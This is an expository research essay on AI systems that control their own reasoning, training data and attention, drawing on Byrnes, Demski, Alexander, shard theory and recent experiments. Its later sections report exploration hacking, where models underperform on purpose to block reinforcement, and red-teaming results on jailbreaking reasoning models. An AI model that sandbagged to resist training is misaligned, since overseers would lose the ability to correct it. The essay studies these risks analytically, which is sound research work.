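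The first step is sound for a forecaster that learns from a fixed dataset. It is less reliable when the system chooses its own data, because each correction can be right even if the data as a whole are misleading.

### An inspection that stops paying

Suppose a system maintains a machine and can inspect it for a fault at each step. Each inspection reduces the system's reward by 0.1 and has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault. Finding one brings an immediate penalty of 1 for the repair but avoids a penalty of 5 for a breakdown k steps later. If later rewards count in full, an inspection changes total reward by −0.1 + 0.1 × (−1 + 5) = 0.3 on average, so the system should inspect at every step.

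Most reinforcement learners discount later rewards. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by d, the value of an inspection is

0.5 × dᵏ − 0.2

At a discount of 0.9 per step, this is 0.015 when the saving comes after 8 steps and −0.006 when it comes after 9. The learner therefore keeps inspecting only if the saving comes within 8 steps. At a discount of 0.99, the limit would be 91 steps.

The prediction rule is still sound. Each inspection moves the system's estimate of the fault rate towards what the inspection found. But evidence becomes scarce when the policy rarely inspects. If it inspects on only 1 percent of steps, 1,000 steps provide about 10 inspections, and the standard error of the estimate is about 9.5 percentage points, almost as large as the fault rate itself. Inspecting at every step would reduce the standard error to about 1 point.

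Suppose the machine now wears out and faults become more common. If the saving comes after 12 steps, inspection becomes worthwhile again once the fault rate passes 24 percent, but the system would have to inspect to learn that the rate had risen. If the saving takes 16 steps or more, its discounted value is smaller than the penalty, so inspection becomes even less attractive as faults become more common.

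Whether this counts as corruption depends on what the discount represents. If a saving of 5 in 20 steps is worth only 0.6 today, the learner is right to stop inspecting and remain ignorant. But designers often discount rewards to make training less noisy, even though they care about later results just as much. The learner then gives up inspections that its designers would want. This could also happen without a discount if training failed to connect the saving with the inspection that produced it.

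### Limited influence

Byrnes replied to Demski that he is a counterexample to the worry about unified agency. He wants his beliefs to be accurate and regards them as a tool, like a pocket calculator, that can serve his goals without sharing them. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent controller determined to plant false beliefs would succeed if it had any influence at all. He therefore thought designers should allow whatever influence is useful while making outright corruption difficult.

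Byrnes thinks the human brain does this in three ways. The part that pursues goals influences where a person looks, what they read and whom they talk to. It also affects the learning rate through the chemical acetylcholine, so that predictions change a lot when accuracy matters and hardly at all when it doesn't. Finally, it influences which memories the brain replays. In each case, the data still determine the direction of the corrections.

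His essay *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* explains why this protection is useful but incomplete. People don't keep opening an empty wallet expecting it to be full of cash, because seeing it empty corrects the belief, even if that is unwelcome. But someone who wanted to believe that socialists tend to be violent could search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top 50, and avoid thinking about how they chose the stories. Ordinary learning from those stories would then produce a sincere belief.

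Control over the learning rate can also bias what a system believes. Suppose the system in the inspection example uses a learning rate of 0.05 when it finds no fault and 0.01 when it finds one. Every correction still moves the estimate towards the evidence, but the estimate settles at around 2 percent instead of 10, because a fault-free result counts five times as much as a fault. Replaying fault-free inspections five times as often has the same effect. The bias disappears if the system has to set the learning rate before it sees the result, because the rate then can't depend on whether the result is welcome. The system can still learn more from important situations.

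Demski largely agreed with Byrnes, but added that the predictor probably has information about what the controller is doing and could correct for it. In the replay example, a predictor with access to the replay rule could give each fault five times the weight and recover the correct estimate of 10 percent. Demski also discussed logical inductors, which are idealised predictors whose forecasts no practical betting strategy can exploit indefinitely. He argued that, in theory, a planner cannot reliably fool a logical inductor as long as the inductor's hardware and inputs remain intact. He therefore thought it would help to guarantee that the predictor has access to the controller's plans.

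Compensation can correct distorted evidence, but it can't replace missing evidence. No reweighting can make ten inspections as informative as a thousand. A predictor that accounts for why it has so few inspections can at least give a wide range for the fault rate, but the controller still has to act on that uncertainty.

### Signals that reward cannot silence

Byrnes's other safeguard deals with missing evidence. He told Demski that the brain's goal-seeking part has only partial influence over learning and replay, because hardwired processes also mark some things as important and the goal-seeking part has no straightforward way to stop them. For example, Byrnes thinks an itch signal passes from the nerves to the brainstem, which then directly restricts what a person can think about. The person may dislike every thought about the itch, but the thoughts that replace it are about the itch too.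 Byrnes gives a similar explanation for why a parent cannot stop imagining accidents when a child is late home.

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes uses an imaginary camper named Ned to show why a brain needs such processes. After an unpleasant event, Ned's redesigned brain adjusts all its connections to make that event less likely. One night he hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The adjustment makes him less keen on camping, which is reasonable. But it also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and less likely to recognise a moving black shape as a spider.

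According to Byrnes, real brains avoid this because the main reward doesn't train every part of them. Prediction error trains low-level perception, while the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward, seem to learn little or nothing. Demski's sealed-off layer would protect Ned's ability to recognise spiders, but it wouldn't make him open his eyes, because opening them is an action.

In the inspection example, the simplest interrupt is a rule that forces an inspection on 5 percent of steps, regardless of the policy. Over 1,000 steps, this provides about 50 inspections and reduces the standard error to about 4 percentage points. The rule lowers the learner's own discounted reward by at most 0.01 per step.

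Another solution is to make ignorance unpleasant. A comment in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, a collection by the blogger Scott Alexander, suggests that evolution made "there might be a lion" scarier than "there is a lion", so that checking brings relief. A penalty of 0.2 for every step without an inspection would keep the system inspecting however late the benefit came. But it would also make the system inspect a machine that never fails, because the penalty for inspecting is only 0.1. Anxious people who check the same lock repeatedly may have a similar problem.

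A designer can also reward the controller separately. Byrnes gives the example of a young songbird that must learn to sing and decide how much to practise. If good singing made practice rewarding, a bird that sang badly would stop practising when it most needed to continue. He cites research suggesting that the part of the bird's brain that controls the song receives more reward when the song sounds better, while the part that chooses whether to practise receives more when it sounds worse.

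Carl Shulman, commenting on *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, suggests training an AI system's planning entirely on the quality of its predictions, for example by its results in comprehensive forecasting tournaments. Bad news would then be as valuable as good news. The questions would have to come from the tournament, because a system that chose its own could pick easy ones. If the system also had to pursue other goals, its actions toward them would need a different reward, which leads back to Demski's two-part design.

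Byrnes expects the danger of deliberate corruption to be greatest in the middle of training, a period he calls the "Fraught Valley". Early on, the controller is too incompetent to undermine the rest of the system. Later, he hopes, it will recognize why accurate beliefs are useful and try to keep them. Demski adds a further stage, in which an extremely capable system might insert false beliefs because it has correctly worked out that they help. But the system in the inspection example stops getting evidence without any plan to deceive itself, simply because gathering it brings too little reward. This can happen even at the stage that Byrnes considers safe.

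### Motivated reasoning as misplaced reinforcement

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants. Alexander's essay *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* explains it as reward training the wrong parts of the brain. If a trip to lion country ends badly, a person should become less inclined to plan such trips. But if their visual system learned in the same way from the unpleasant experience of seeing a lion, it would learn not to recognise lions. Alexander therefore distinguishes between brain regions that use reward to learn behaviour and regions that form beliefs without it.

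Some activities involve both behaviour and perception. Most people who noticed a yellowish blob at the edge of their vision would turn to find out what it was. Yet people who suspect that they are behind on their taxes often dread opening the program that would show whether they are. Alexander speculates that a novel task such as doing taxes uses some brain regions that are trained by reward and some that are not. If reward trained all of them, people could convince themselves that they had paid, and even if it trained only a small share, they might learn not to check.

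Several readers objected that ordinary reinforcement learning already explains why people see lions. Noticing a lion is unpleasant, but being eaten is much worse, so a system that maximises total reward should learn to notice. On this view, taxes and politics differ from lions only because the consequences arrive later or are harder to trace. This closely resembles the inspection example, where the system keeps looking if the saving comes after 8 steps but not if it comes after 9.

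Alexander replied with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. A green arrow feels good and a red one feels bad, and no later event punishes a mistake about the colour. Yet the investor never begins to see red arrows as green. This is a good argument that something other than later punishment keeps perception accurate, but it does not prove that reward has no effect on perception. Alexander acknowledges that reward might shape only the broad principles of vision, in which case the brain could not change how it sees one arrow without damaging the rest of its vision.

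A reader called Fox objected on more technical grounds that a reinforcement learner should compare actions given the situation it is in. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying, and failing to see the lion doesn't remove it. When the learner is uncertain, it should act on the probabilities that follow from its evidence, which again favours seeing clearly. Fox concluded that people who leave tax letters unopened have a faulty reward, because opening the letter hurts more than they expect to gain. Alexander replied by describing a walk through a friend's kitchen while he was on a diet. He wanted to know whether there were brownies but was afraid of eating them, so he looked at the edge of the counter and avoided the part where they were most likely to be. He took this as evidence that his brain does not combine its information as well as Fox's theory requires.

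Another reader, Gabriel, who trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, thinks that the brain learns the value of everything important, good or bad, and then acts to reach something better. In his account, an idea gets attention according to its probability of being right multiplied by its value if it is right. When feedback about the probabilities is poor, the value dominates. A pleasant idea with a 10 percent chance of being right and a value of 10 would compete equally with a duller one with a 50 percent chance and a value of 2.

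John Wentworth, in *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, attributes motivated reasoning to a conflict between two planners. His example is a person playing a computer game at 10 pm who knows it is time for bed. In his view, humans have had a short-sighted planner throughout their evolution, and it looks for thoughts that will keep the good feelings coming. They evolved a long-range planner only recently, and the short-sighted one has learned to influence it with thoughts such as "this turn isn't a very natural stopping point". Wentworth regards this as a harmful fault that evolution has not had time to remove. He rejects the common view that people deceive themselves mainly to persuade others, since nobody else needs persuading about the game. One commenter objected that gamblers overestimate their chances without any obvious short-term benefit, unless the belief is itself a benefit.

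Byrnes answered that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation, just as nobody has to explain why humans cannot fly. He thinks humans and other mammals plan by searching for thoughts that seem good. When a possibility is unpleasant, they naturally discover that they can stop thinking about it. *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* gives the example of an engineer who tries to imagine how a device might fail. The engineer has to keep an unwelcome outcome in mind, and so tends to stop early. This is why companies give the job to a separate "red team" that wants to find failures.

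The same essay predicts that motivated reasoning should be rare when a mistake quickly harms the person who makes it, and common when it does not. This seems easy to test. Few people deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, because they will get wet if they are wrong, but a mistaken political opinion rarely has direct consequences for the person who holds it.

Reinforcement is one possible explanation of motivated reasoning. Simon and Read offer another in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, where they explain it and several other biases as by-products of the mind's effort to make its beliefs and goals fit together. Under their theory, a strong desire can distort the whole network of beliefs even if the person has never been rewarded for looking away. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change what people had been rewarded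 for attending to while keeping their wishes the same.

### What people look at and what they avoid

Reward affects human attention. A colour that once signalled a reward keeps attracting attention when it no longer matters, even in tasks where looking at it is counterproductive. Anderson (2018) describes a competition in the brain's parietal cortex between past reward, current goals and physical features such as brightness. Past reward has much the same effect as making the object brighter. This supports the idea that attention can be trained, but it also shows that trained attention can become a habit that no longer serves the person's goals.

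Threat provides a better test of Alexander's account. If unpleasant results simply taught people not to look, they should avoid looking at anything they know will hurt them. Mikhael, Watson and colleagues (2021) tested this with an eye-tracker in *You Do It to Yourself*. Participants had to find a diamond among five circles and look at it as quickly as possible. On most trials one circle was blue or orange. Looking at one of these colours set off a loud burst of noise half of the time, while looking at the other never did. Participants could avoid every burst by not looking at the first colour.

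After an initial phase, the researchers explained this to half of the 60 participants. Those participants then looked at the noisy colour much more often than at the safe one, and the difference was larger than in the uninformed group. In the informed group, 83 percent correctly said that they had caused the noise, compared with 20 percent of the others, so lack of understanding cannot explain the result. However, some informed participants may have been trying to work out why the noise came only half of the time.

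A second experiment ruled out that possibility. The noise came every time, all 27 participants knew the rule, and in the second half they earned money for finding the diamond quickly. They still looked at the noisy colour more often than at the safe one. This slowed them down. They took an average of 477 milliseconds to find the diamond when the noisy colour was present and 409 when the safe one was, which lost them about 7 points out of 59 on each trial with the noisy colour.

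This is how an interrupt that reward cannot turn off should behave. The interrupt was at least partly learned, since neither colour meant anything to the participants before the experiment. At most, the brain has a built-in tendency to attend to whatever predicts harm, and it learns from experience which things do. The experiment doesn't rule out that reward could eventually overcome this tendency, because each participant completed only a few hundred trials.

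Experiments with monkeys also suggest that attention is guided by its own measure of importance. *Amygdala neural activity reflects spatial attention towards stimuli promising reward* reports that monkeys paid more attention to cues for a reward or an unpleasant puff of air than to neutral cues. The monkeys could avoid the puff by detecting a target, but they missed 45 percent of the targets at the puff cue's location and so continued to associate the cue with punishment. This makes it less likely that the cue attracted them as a promise of relief. The result fits Byrnes's proposal, in a comment in Alexander's collection, that one part of the visual system receives a reward for noticing anything scary or exciting.

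An interrupt that goals cannot switch off will sometimes continue long after the danger has passed. The review *Selection history* describes experiments in which combat images captured attention more strongly in veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder than in healthy people.

People do look away from threats when they have more time. *Appetitive and aversive outcome associations modulate exogenous cueing* reports that cues for losing money quickly captured attention, which then moved elsewhere. Earlier studies with electric shocks had found that attention stayed on the cue. In a slower search task, people actively avoided looking at objects associated with shocks, although some evidence suggested that the objects still drew their attention without an eye movement. Two experiments in *Anticipatory attentional avoidance in learned threat associations* (2026) found that people avoided the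 location of a cue that predicted threatening content. That paper interprets avoidance as the first response, which conflicts with the studies of rapid capture. The type of threat or the timing of the task may explain the difference.

People can avoid information by choosing not to look at it, as when they leave a letter unopened. In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, people who had taken a placebo sought more information about possible gains than about possible losses. People who had taken L-DOPA, a drug that increases dopamine function, did not show this difference. The experiment therefore links the preference for good news to dopamine, which is also central to learning from reward. But as the paper's reviewers pointed out, the information had no practical use, so people lost nothing by preferring good news. They might behave differently if ignorance led to worse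 decisions.

These results fit Byrnes's division between involuntary attention, which responds to anything important, and voluntary attention, which responds to reward. They are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Alexander's theory, in which an unpleasant sight makes people less likely to look, but he had already suggested that reward trains only some parts of the brain. None of the experiments showed both that people learned to avoid a source of evidence because it was unpleasant and that their beliefs then became less accurate.

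### Has an artificial system shown the effect?

Byrnes believes the problem will arise in any highly capable AI system. He argues that a system that can use its full intelligence and motivation to choose what to think about and learn from will be susceptible to motivated reasoning, and he doubts that a system without this freedom could do innovative science at a human level. GPT-4 was his example of a system without it. Language models have since learned through reinforcement to control how long they think and what they keep in memory, so they now have some of this freedom. His argument shows at most that such systems are susceptible, not that the effect will be large. He expects a sufficiently intelligent system to see the value of accurate beliefs and develop habits that correct most of the distortion.

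The closest experiment studied reasoning rather than the collection of evidence. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement to train a small language model to behave in ways that conflicted with its later instructions, and the model increasingly wrote plausible justifications for disobeying them.

Other experiments have produced parts of the effect. Curious agents have wasted time watching a noisy television, and routers have given some of their experts too little training data. Those failures occurred because the policy favored the wrong thing or stopped exploring too soon, not because it learned to avoid useful evidence to escape a penalty.

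The inspection example could easily be made into an experiment. A researcher could train one policy with the saving after 4 steps and another with the saving after 12, gradually raise the fault rate from 10 to 20 percent, and compare each system's forecasts with those of an identical predictor that inspects at random on half of the steps. If Demski's concern is justified, the second system's forecasts should fall behind the true fault rate, even though all three use the same prediction rule. Adding forced inspections would show how much of this lag a simple interrupt can prevent.

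## Does control over its own computation turn a predictor into an agent?

A system that decides whether to inspect a machine chooses its output for its later effects, which a pure predictor does not do. Byrnes uses this difference to separate agents from predictors. In the comments on his essay *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, he calls a system a goal-seeking agent if it chooses its outputs partly for the later effects that its model of the world predicts. A learned control policy nearly meets this definition, because training selects its outputs for their effects. But many of those effects do not extend beyond a single calculation. Whether the system also acquires aims in the outside world depends largely on which effects can change its reward and how long after a choice the reward still counts.

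### Why pure prediction might be safe

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could be a tool instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user decides whether to follow it. The program does not act to maximise anything, so it has no incentive to deceive anyone.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, state the hope more precisely for language models. They imagine a myopic predictor, which makes each output the best available prediction and never chooses an early output to make later predictions easier. Such a predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer to predict better, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. Hubinger and colleagues think designers have a better chance of instilling this aim than most others because prediction is a simple objective.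 But they assume the predictor is myopic, and training on prediction does not guarantee that it will be.

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes gives two reasons why ordinary training should not encourage a predictor to interfere with the world. First, the correct answer usually exists before the system guesses, so the guess has no normal way to change it. Second, backpropagation gives credit only for the intended steps of the calculation. Suppose a network's activity happened to disturb the computer's memory and overwrite the correct answer with the network's own guess. The error would fall to zero, but backpropagation would not credit the disturbance because it isn't part of the formula being differentiated. Training would be as likely to remove this behavior as to preserve it. Trial-and-error learning, by contrast, would strengthen whatever had preceded the better score.

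A learned control policy removes some of this protection. In the four-stream example, the choice to read stream D is an early output made to improve later predictions, so the system is no longer myopic. Policy gradient methods learn by trial and error, so they can reinforce a useful but unintended side effect if the system happens to produce it often enough.

### Do agents perform better than tools?

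Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents. In his proof that agents perform at least as well, an agent can match any tool by choosing only to answer questions, and it can do better wherever an action helps. The proof requires that the agent have enough data to learn when acting is useless and a horizon long enough to benefit from exploration. These conditions matter in practice, since Clark and colleagues' reinforcement-trained routers had far more freedom than a fixed hash, yet the badly tuned ones did worse.

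A system that chooses its own data can learn from far less of it. Suppose a classifier has to locate the boundary between two categories on a line, to within a thousandth of the line's length. With randomly drawn examples, it needs on the order of 1,000 labels. If it picks each example itself, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs only about 10. This supports choosing data based on earlier answers, but it isn't evidence for training that choice by reward, because halving the interval is a fixed rule. Many of Branwen's other examples from statistics, such as medical trials that stop early, have the same limitation.

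He also cites a result about queues in which a small amount of choice is nearly as good as a lot. Joining the shorter of two randomly chosen queues makes the longest expected delay much shorter than joining one at random, while comparing three or more adds little. If computation works the same way, a system could get most of the benefit of control from a few narrow choices.

Branwen's economic argument is that requiring human approval slows a system down and can make its results worse. If a person accounts for half of the time a trading program takes to act, even infinitely fast software could only double the overall speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the human partner originally chose most of the moves. From around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. His further reading includes a dissenting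 work, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which argues that narrow tools will win economically.

The economic argument applies to actions in the world, while much of the argument about intelligence applies to choices inside the system. A company could accept the argument about intelligence but resist the economic one by letting a model choose its own computations and having a person approve every outside action. Waiting for approval would slow the company down, and Branwen expects competitors not to wait.

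None of this shows that choosing computations makes a system dangerous. Branwen assumes that agents can do harm and argues that tools are not a stable alternative. A router that sends a token to one expert instead of another gets better at prediction without acquiring any aim beyond predicting the next word. But a system without aims can still do harm. Branwen points out that many drivers follow Google Maps routes, which changes the traffic and can make it worse.

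### How far a control output reaches

For the question of agency, it is more useful to sort the five kinds of control output in the first section by where their effects end than by what they set.

| Where the effects end | Examples | What reward can reinforce | Usual time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the current calculation | Choosing an expert, stopping a chain of thought | Computations that improve this answer | One answer |
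| In what the system learns | Choosing training examples or a learning rate | Data and settings that improve later performance | One update or many |
| In the outside world | Searches, tool calls, messages | Anything that raises the score, including changes to the world | A whole task or longer |

Training may give credit to every token in a 10,000-token chain of thought, but if the reward compares the final answer with a recorded solution, nothing that happens after the answer affects the reward. The system can learn to plan its calculation without any reason to plan beyond it. Whether it has such a reason depends on the reward as much as on the control output. If a person scores the answer instead, the system can earn reward by using its chain of thought to find words that please that person, so the reward depends on an effect outside the computation.

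Tool calls can affect more than the system's own computation. A search query may only fetch information, much like choosing which stream to read, but a command that edits a file changes what later commands will find. Reward at the end of the task reinforces both kinds of action if they helped. Branwen cites YouTube's move from predicting the next video to using REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. A next-video predictor learns from what the viewer watched. If the reward covers a longer period, a recommendation can also get credit for changing what the viewer wants to watch later.

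### When a predictor's outputs shape its inputs

Byrnes calls an environment interactive if the system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states. Ordinary language-model training is not interactive, because the order of the documents does not depend on the model's guesses. In his example of an interactive environment, a predictor fills in the blank in "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is [BLANK]", and researchers then train it on journal articles about the material it named.

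Suppose articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear. Byrnes worried that the system might evaluate each answer together with the articles that would follow it, rate the hematite scenario as more plausible overall, and answer "hematite" for that reason. Its answer would then partly serve to control what it read next.

A commenter called interstice objected that gradient descent does not encourage this. When the model reads a confusing article about pyrite, training improves its predictions of such articles, but does not make the earlier answer "pyrite" less likely. A model can also anticipate later text without trying to influence it, as when it considers the next word to choose between "a" and "an" after "I bought". Byrnes accepted that his scenario involved a reasoning error, although he thought a practical system might make it. By 2021 he regarded it as one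 ordinary mistake among many, which should fade as the system learned.

The objection fails if reward trains the answer. Suppose the average loss per word is 3 for articles about pyrite and 2 for articles about hematite, and each article has 1,000 words. If the designer rewards the choice of material for low total loss on the article that follows, the reward for naming hematite is 1,000 higher than for naming pyrite. A policy gradient would teach the system to name hematite whether or not it makes good solar cells. Rewarding the system for useful final advice would avoid this problem, but it would still train the system to choose its outputs for their consequences.

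Interaction can distort predictions even without any reward. Byrnes imagines people secretly watching a system's forecasts of share prices. They buy when it forecasts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it forecasts a fall. Suppose that forecasts of a rise come true 90 percent of the time and forecasts of a fall only 50 percent, and that the system reverses its forecast after each mistake. It will then be five times as likely to reverse a forecast of a fall as a forecast of a rise, so it will end up forecasting rises about 83 percent of the time.

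The system's forecasts now help cause what they predict, even though it has no goal of raising prices. Byrnes proposes either to stop acting on the forecasts or to tell the system about the purchases so that it can learn why the price rose. Demski suggests giving the predictor access to the controller's plans, which would have the same effect in a system that acts on its own forecasts.

### Learning which data to learn from

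A system that selects its own training data is more deeply interactive, because its outputs change the weights that produce its later outputs. *Experience Replay Optimization* (2019) proposed a simple version for reinforcement learners that replay stored experiences. A learned replay policy picks each batch to help the learner earn more reward and learn more efficiently.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, went further with a method called SEAL, in which a language model writes its own training data. In one experiment, the model had to absorb the facts in a short passage. Each round of training had four steps:

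1. The model reads the passage and writes several "self-edits", each a list of statements that follow from the text.
2. For each self-edit, the program trains a copy of the model on those statements.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program trains the original model to imitate the self-edit that improved the answers most.

Accuracy on the questions rose from 33.5 to 47.0 percent, and the model's own data worked better than data from GPT-4.1. The researchers first tried GRPO and PPO, but training was unstable, so they trained the model to imitate the successful samples instead.

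In another experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, each with a few solved examples. It could rotate or flip the examples, set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and pick which tokens counted towards the loss. Zweiger and colleagues used 11 puzzles for training and 8 for testing, with five self-edits for each test puzzle. After reinforcement, 29 of the 40 self-edits (72.5 percent) led to a correct solution, compared with 20 percent before. The model solved none of the puzzles without adapting its weights. Settings that people had worked out by hand did better still, though the comparison favours them because the researchers had kept only puzzles that a good configuration could solve. The experiment shows that a model can learn to control its own learning, but not that it does so better than a skilled designer.

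The reward in SEAL covers a single update. During training, the program tests each altered copy and then returns to the original, so one self-edit cannot make the next more effective. How much a self-edit helps depends on the model's current weights, which change from round to round, but the calculation of each update ignores this dependence and treats the reward as fixed. Training therefore does not reward the model for changes that would help it score well later.

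Computation is a practical reason to measure the reward after only one update. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up with the same kind of reward, tested 15 self-edits for each of 50 passages, so every round required 750 training runs on clones of the model. Measuring the reward after ten successive updates would require about 7,500 runs. Designers may still decide that the extra computation is worthwhile, since some data only become useful after the system has learned something else.

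### Can a system steer its own later values?

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, suggests that systems that control their own attention could influence their own values. According to David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, reward strengthens whichever computations were active shortly before it arrived. These computations, called shards, then influence behaviour in similar situations. For example, a baby that gets a lollipop into its mouth becomes more likely to reach for bright red discs. Since this account doesn't limit reinforcement to bodily movements, reward can also strengthen turning attention to something or recalling it, and what a system attends to affects what it learns next.

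Udell gives the example of a student who dislikes their own egotistical streak and turns down a place at a prestigious law school. The student expects that the school would reward their egotism until it took over, and their other values lead them to decline. He also speculates that shards might feed chosen material into the brain's predictive learning to reinforce themselves or weaken their rivals. He introduced this idea to explain why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they age, and he calls it "underexplained".

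A system's dispositions can drift in this way without any foresight. Suppose a system makes cautious and risky plans equally often, and selects some of its past plans to train on. For some accidental reason, it is 1.5 times as likely to select a risky plan as a cautious one. If each round of training makes its new plans match the selection, the odds of a risky plan are 1.5 to 1 after one round and about 7.6 to 1 after five, when 88 percent of its plans are risky. A reward for good results could correct the drift if cautious plans worked better, but nothing would correct it if both kinds earned the same reward.

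Deliberate steering, like the student's, requires much more. The system would have to predict how training will change it, prefer one outcome, and choose its data accordingly. Reward can teach such a strategy only if it is measured after the system has changed and training credits it to the choice of data. SEAL's reward meets both conditions, but it covers only one update and measures only performance on the task. It can therefore teach a model to write data that improve its answers, but gives it no incentive to protect a value through later training. A system might also reach the strategy by reasoning, as the student does, but it would need to understand its own training well.

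The human evidence is also weak. The student's decision is an illustration rather than an experiment, and ordinary foresight explains it without shards. A 2024 critique, *Shard theory is it true for humans*, accepts that learning depends on context but argues that the theory neglects top-down influences on what people come to value.

Designers also have a great deal of control. Zweiger and colleagues chose the passages, the questions, the available tools and the reward, and the model chose only within those limits. Byrnes argued more broadly to LawrenceC, a researcher who had published a critique of shard theory, that programmers do not want their systems to exploit the reward and can keep changing the training until the problem goes away. LawrenceC asked how they would know when to stop a training run that had begun to go wrong. Programmers can correct only the problems they detect, and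 a gradual change in what a system selects might not affect their measurements.

Turner raised a different limit on designers in the same discussion. Training updates a system only on what it did. If a game-playing program could earn a million points through a glitch that takes 300 precise moves, the reward would have no effect on a program that never found the glitch. A system that controls what it tries therefore has some control over what it can learn from reward.

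This control is powerful because group-based training learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same task. Suppose training samples 16 responses to each task, as DeepSeek did. If the model succeeds on 5 percent of attempts, 56 percent of groups will contain at least one success to reinforce. If it holds its success rate down to 1 in 10,000, only about one group in 600 will. In the rest, every response gets the same reward and the model learns nothing, so the model would be deliberately causing the starvation described earlier.

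Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested whether language models can resist training in this way. They first trained models to follow specific strategies for underperforming. Reinforcement learning then failed to bring out these models' abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks, although the models still performed well on related tasks. In the same study, current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training, and did so more often when they picked up that information indirectly from their environment than when they received it directly.

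The experiment shows that a model can block reinforcement by choosing what to try, but the researchers had taught the models to resist. Reasoning about a strategy is also not the same as carrying it out, and the models were concealing abilities rather than protecting values. Nobody appears to have shown a system choosing its own training data to keep a value that reward would otherwise have changed.

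## What has gone wrong in practice, and what keeps it in check?

The failures researchers have measured are more ordinary than a model resisting its own training. Some models that learned to keep their reasoning short became worse at refusing harmful requests, or at admitting that a question had no answer. Short reasoning also gives a monitor less to read, and text from outsiders can change how much a model thinks. Each problem has a partial remedy, but most of the remedies have little direct evidence behind them.

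### Does a model that thinks less also check less?

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models with shortened chains of thought to the original models. The comparison included L1 and Thinkless, two of the methods that use reinforcement to control length. One test gave the models 400 harmful requests and measured the share of responses that a separate safety model classed as safe. Another asked questions whose accompanying text did not contain the answer, and the model had to say that the answer was missing. The table gives the scores, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

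| Model and method | Safe responses | Truthful about missing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 68.8% (682) | 75.8% (523) |
| Qwen3-8B, L1 | 58.8% (553) | 79.0% (373) |
| Qwen3-8B, TokenSkip | 65.3% (500) | 75.0% (428) |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B, original | 21.5% (655) | 51.0% (1,125) |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B, L1 | 20.3% (643) | 34.6% (395) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, original | 18.3% (552) | 53.2% (487) |
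| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, Thinkless | 15.3% (769) | 36.4% (691) |

L1 lowered the safety of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful requests by 10 points. The model also completed more of a set of harmful multi-step tasks, 61.7 percent, up from 55.5. But it became slightly more truthful about missing answers and better at answering questions in 29 languages. In the smaller DeepScaleR, L1 hardly affected safety but reduced truthfulness by 16 points. A developer who tested only mathematics would have missed all these changes. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of methods for shortening reasoning, had already warned that the designers of these methods often overlook such risks.

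Shorter reasoning alone cannot explain the losses. TokenSkip, which removes individual tokens from the reasoning, shortened Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful requests by 27 percent and lost 3.5 points. L1 shortened them by only 19 percent but lost 10 points. Thinkless wrote more than its base model on both tests but still did worse.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that training for brevity may overwrite part of the earlier safety training, or that the model may no longer write the text in which it would have reconsidered a harmful answer. Thinkless fits the first explanation better, because on average it had more text in which to reconsider. But the researchers compared each model only with its original version, so the same amount of mathematics training without any pressure on length might have done similar damage.

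The 10-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of a difference between two models on 400 requests is about 3 points. The smaller differences could be due to chance. The safety model also disagreed with human judges on about 10 percent of 513 sampled responses.

Zeng and colleagues combine each score with the length of the reasoning. They square the ratio of new score to old, multiply it by the square root of the ratio of old length to new, and count a result above 1 as a net benefit. One shortened version of QwQ, a model with 32 billion weights, gets 1.02 for safety because its reasoning was half as long, even though its safe responses fell from 64.2 to 54.2 percent. That seems a poor trade-off, and it shows how rewarding lower compute use can hide a loss. Zeng and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the raw changes too.

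A higher safety score can also be misleading. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined methods that save memory, such as storing a model's weights less precisely. Better reasoning was associated with higher harmfulness ratings, and the apparent gains in safety came mainly from weaker reasoning. A model that answers a harmful request badly may look safer than one that answers it well, even though it is no better at refusing.

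To isolate the effect of thinking time, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the amount of reasoning in two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without changing the weights. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. The researchers then tested each level with 80 prompts that had worked at other levels. At the lowest level 36 percent succeeded, compared with 19 percent at the highest.

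More thinking helped mainly when the policy was clear. When it was ambiguous, an attacker could often find a version of the request that arguably broke no rule, and extra reasoning made little difference. The researchers chose how much the model thought, so their results show the harm that thinking less can do, but not that a learned control policy will think less in dangerous cases.

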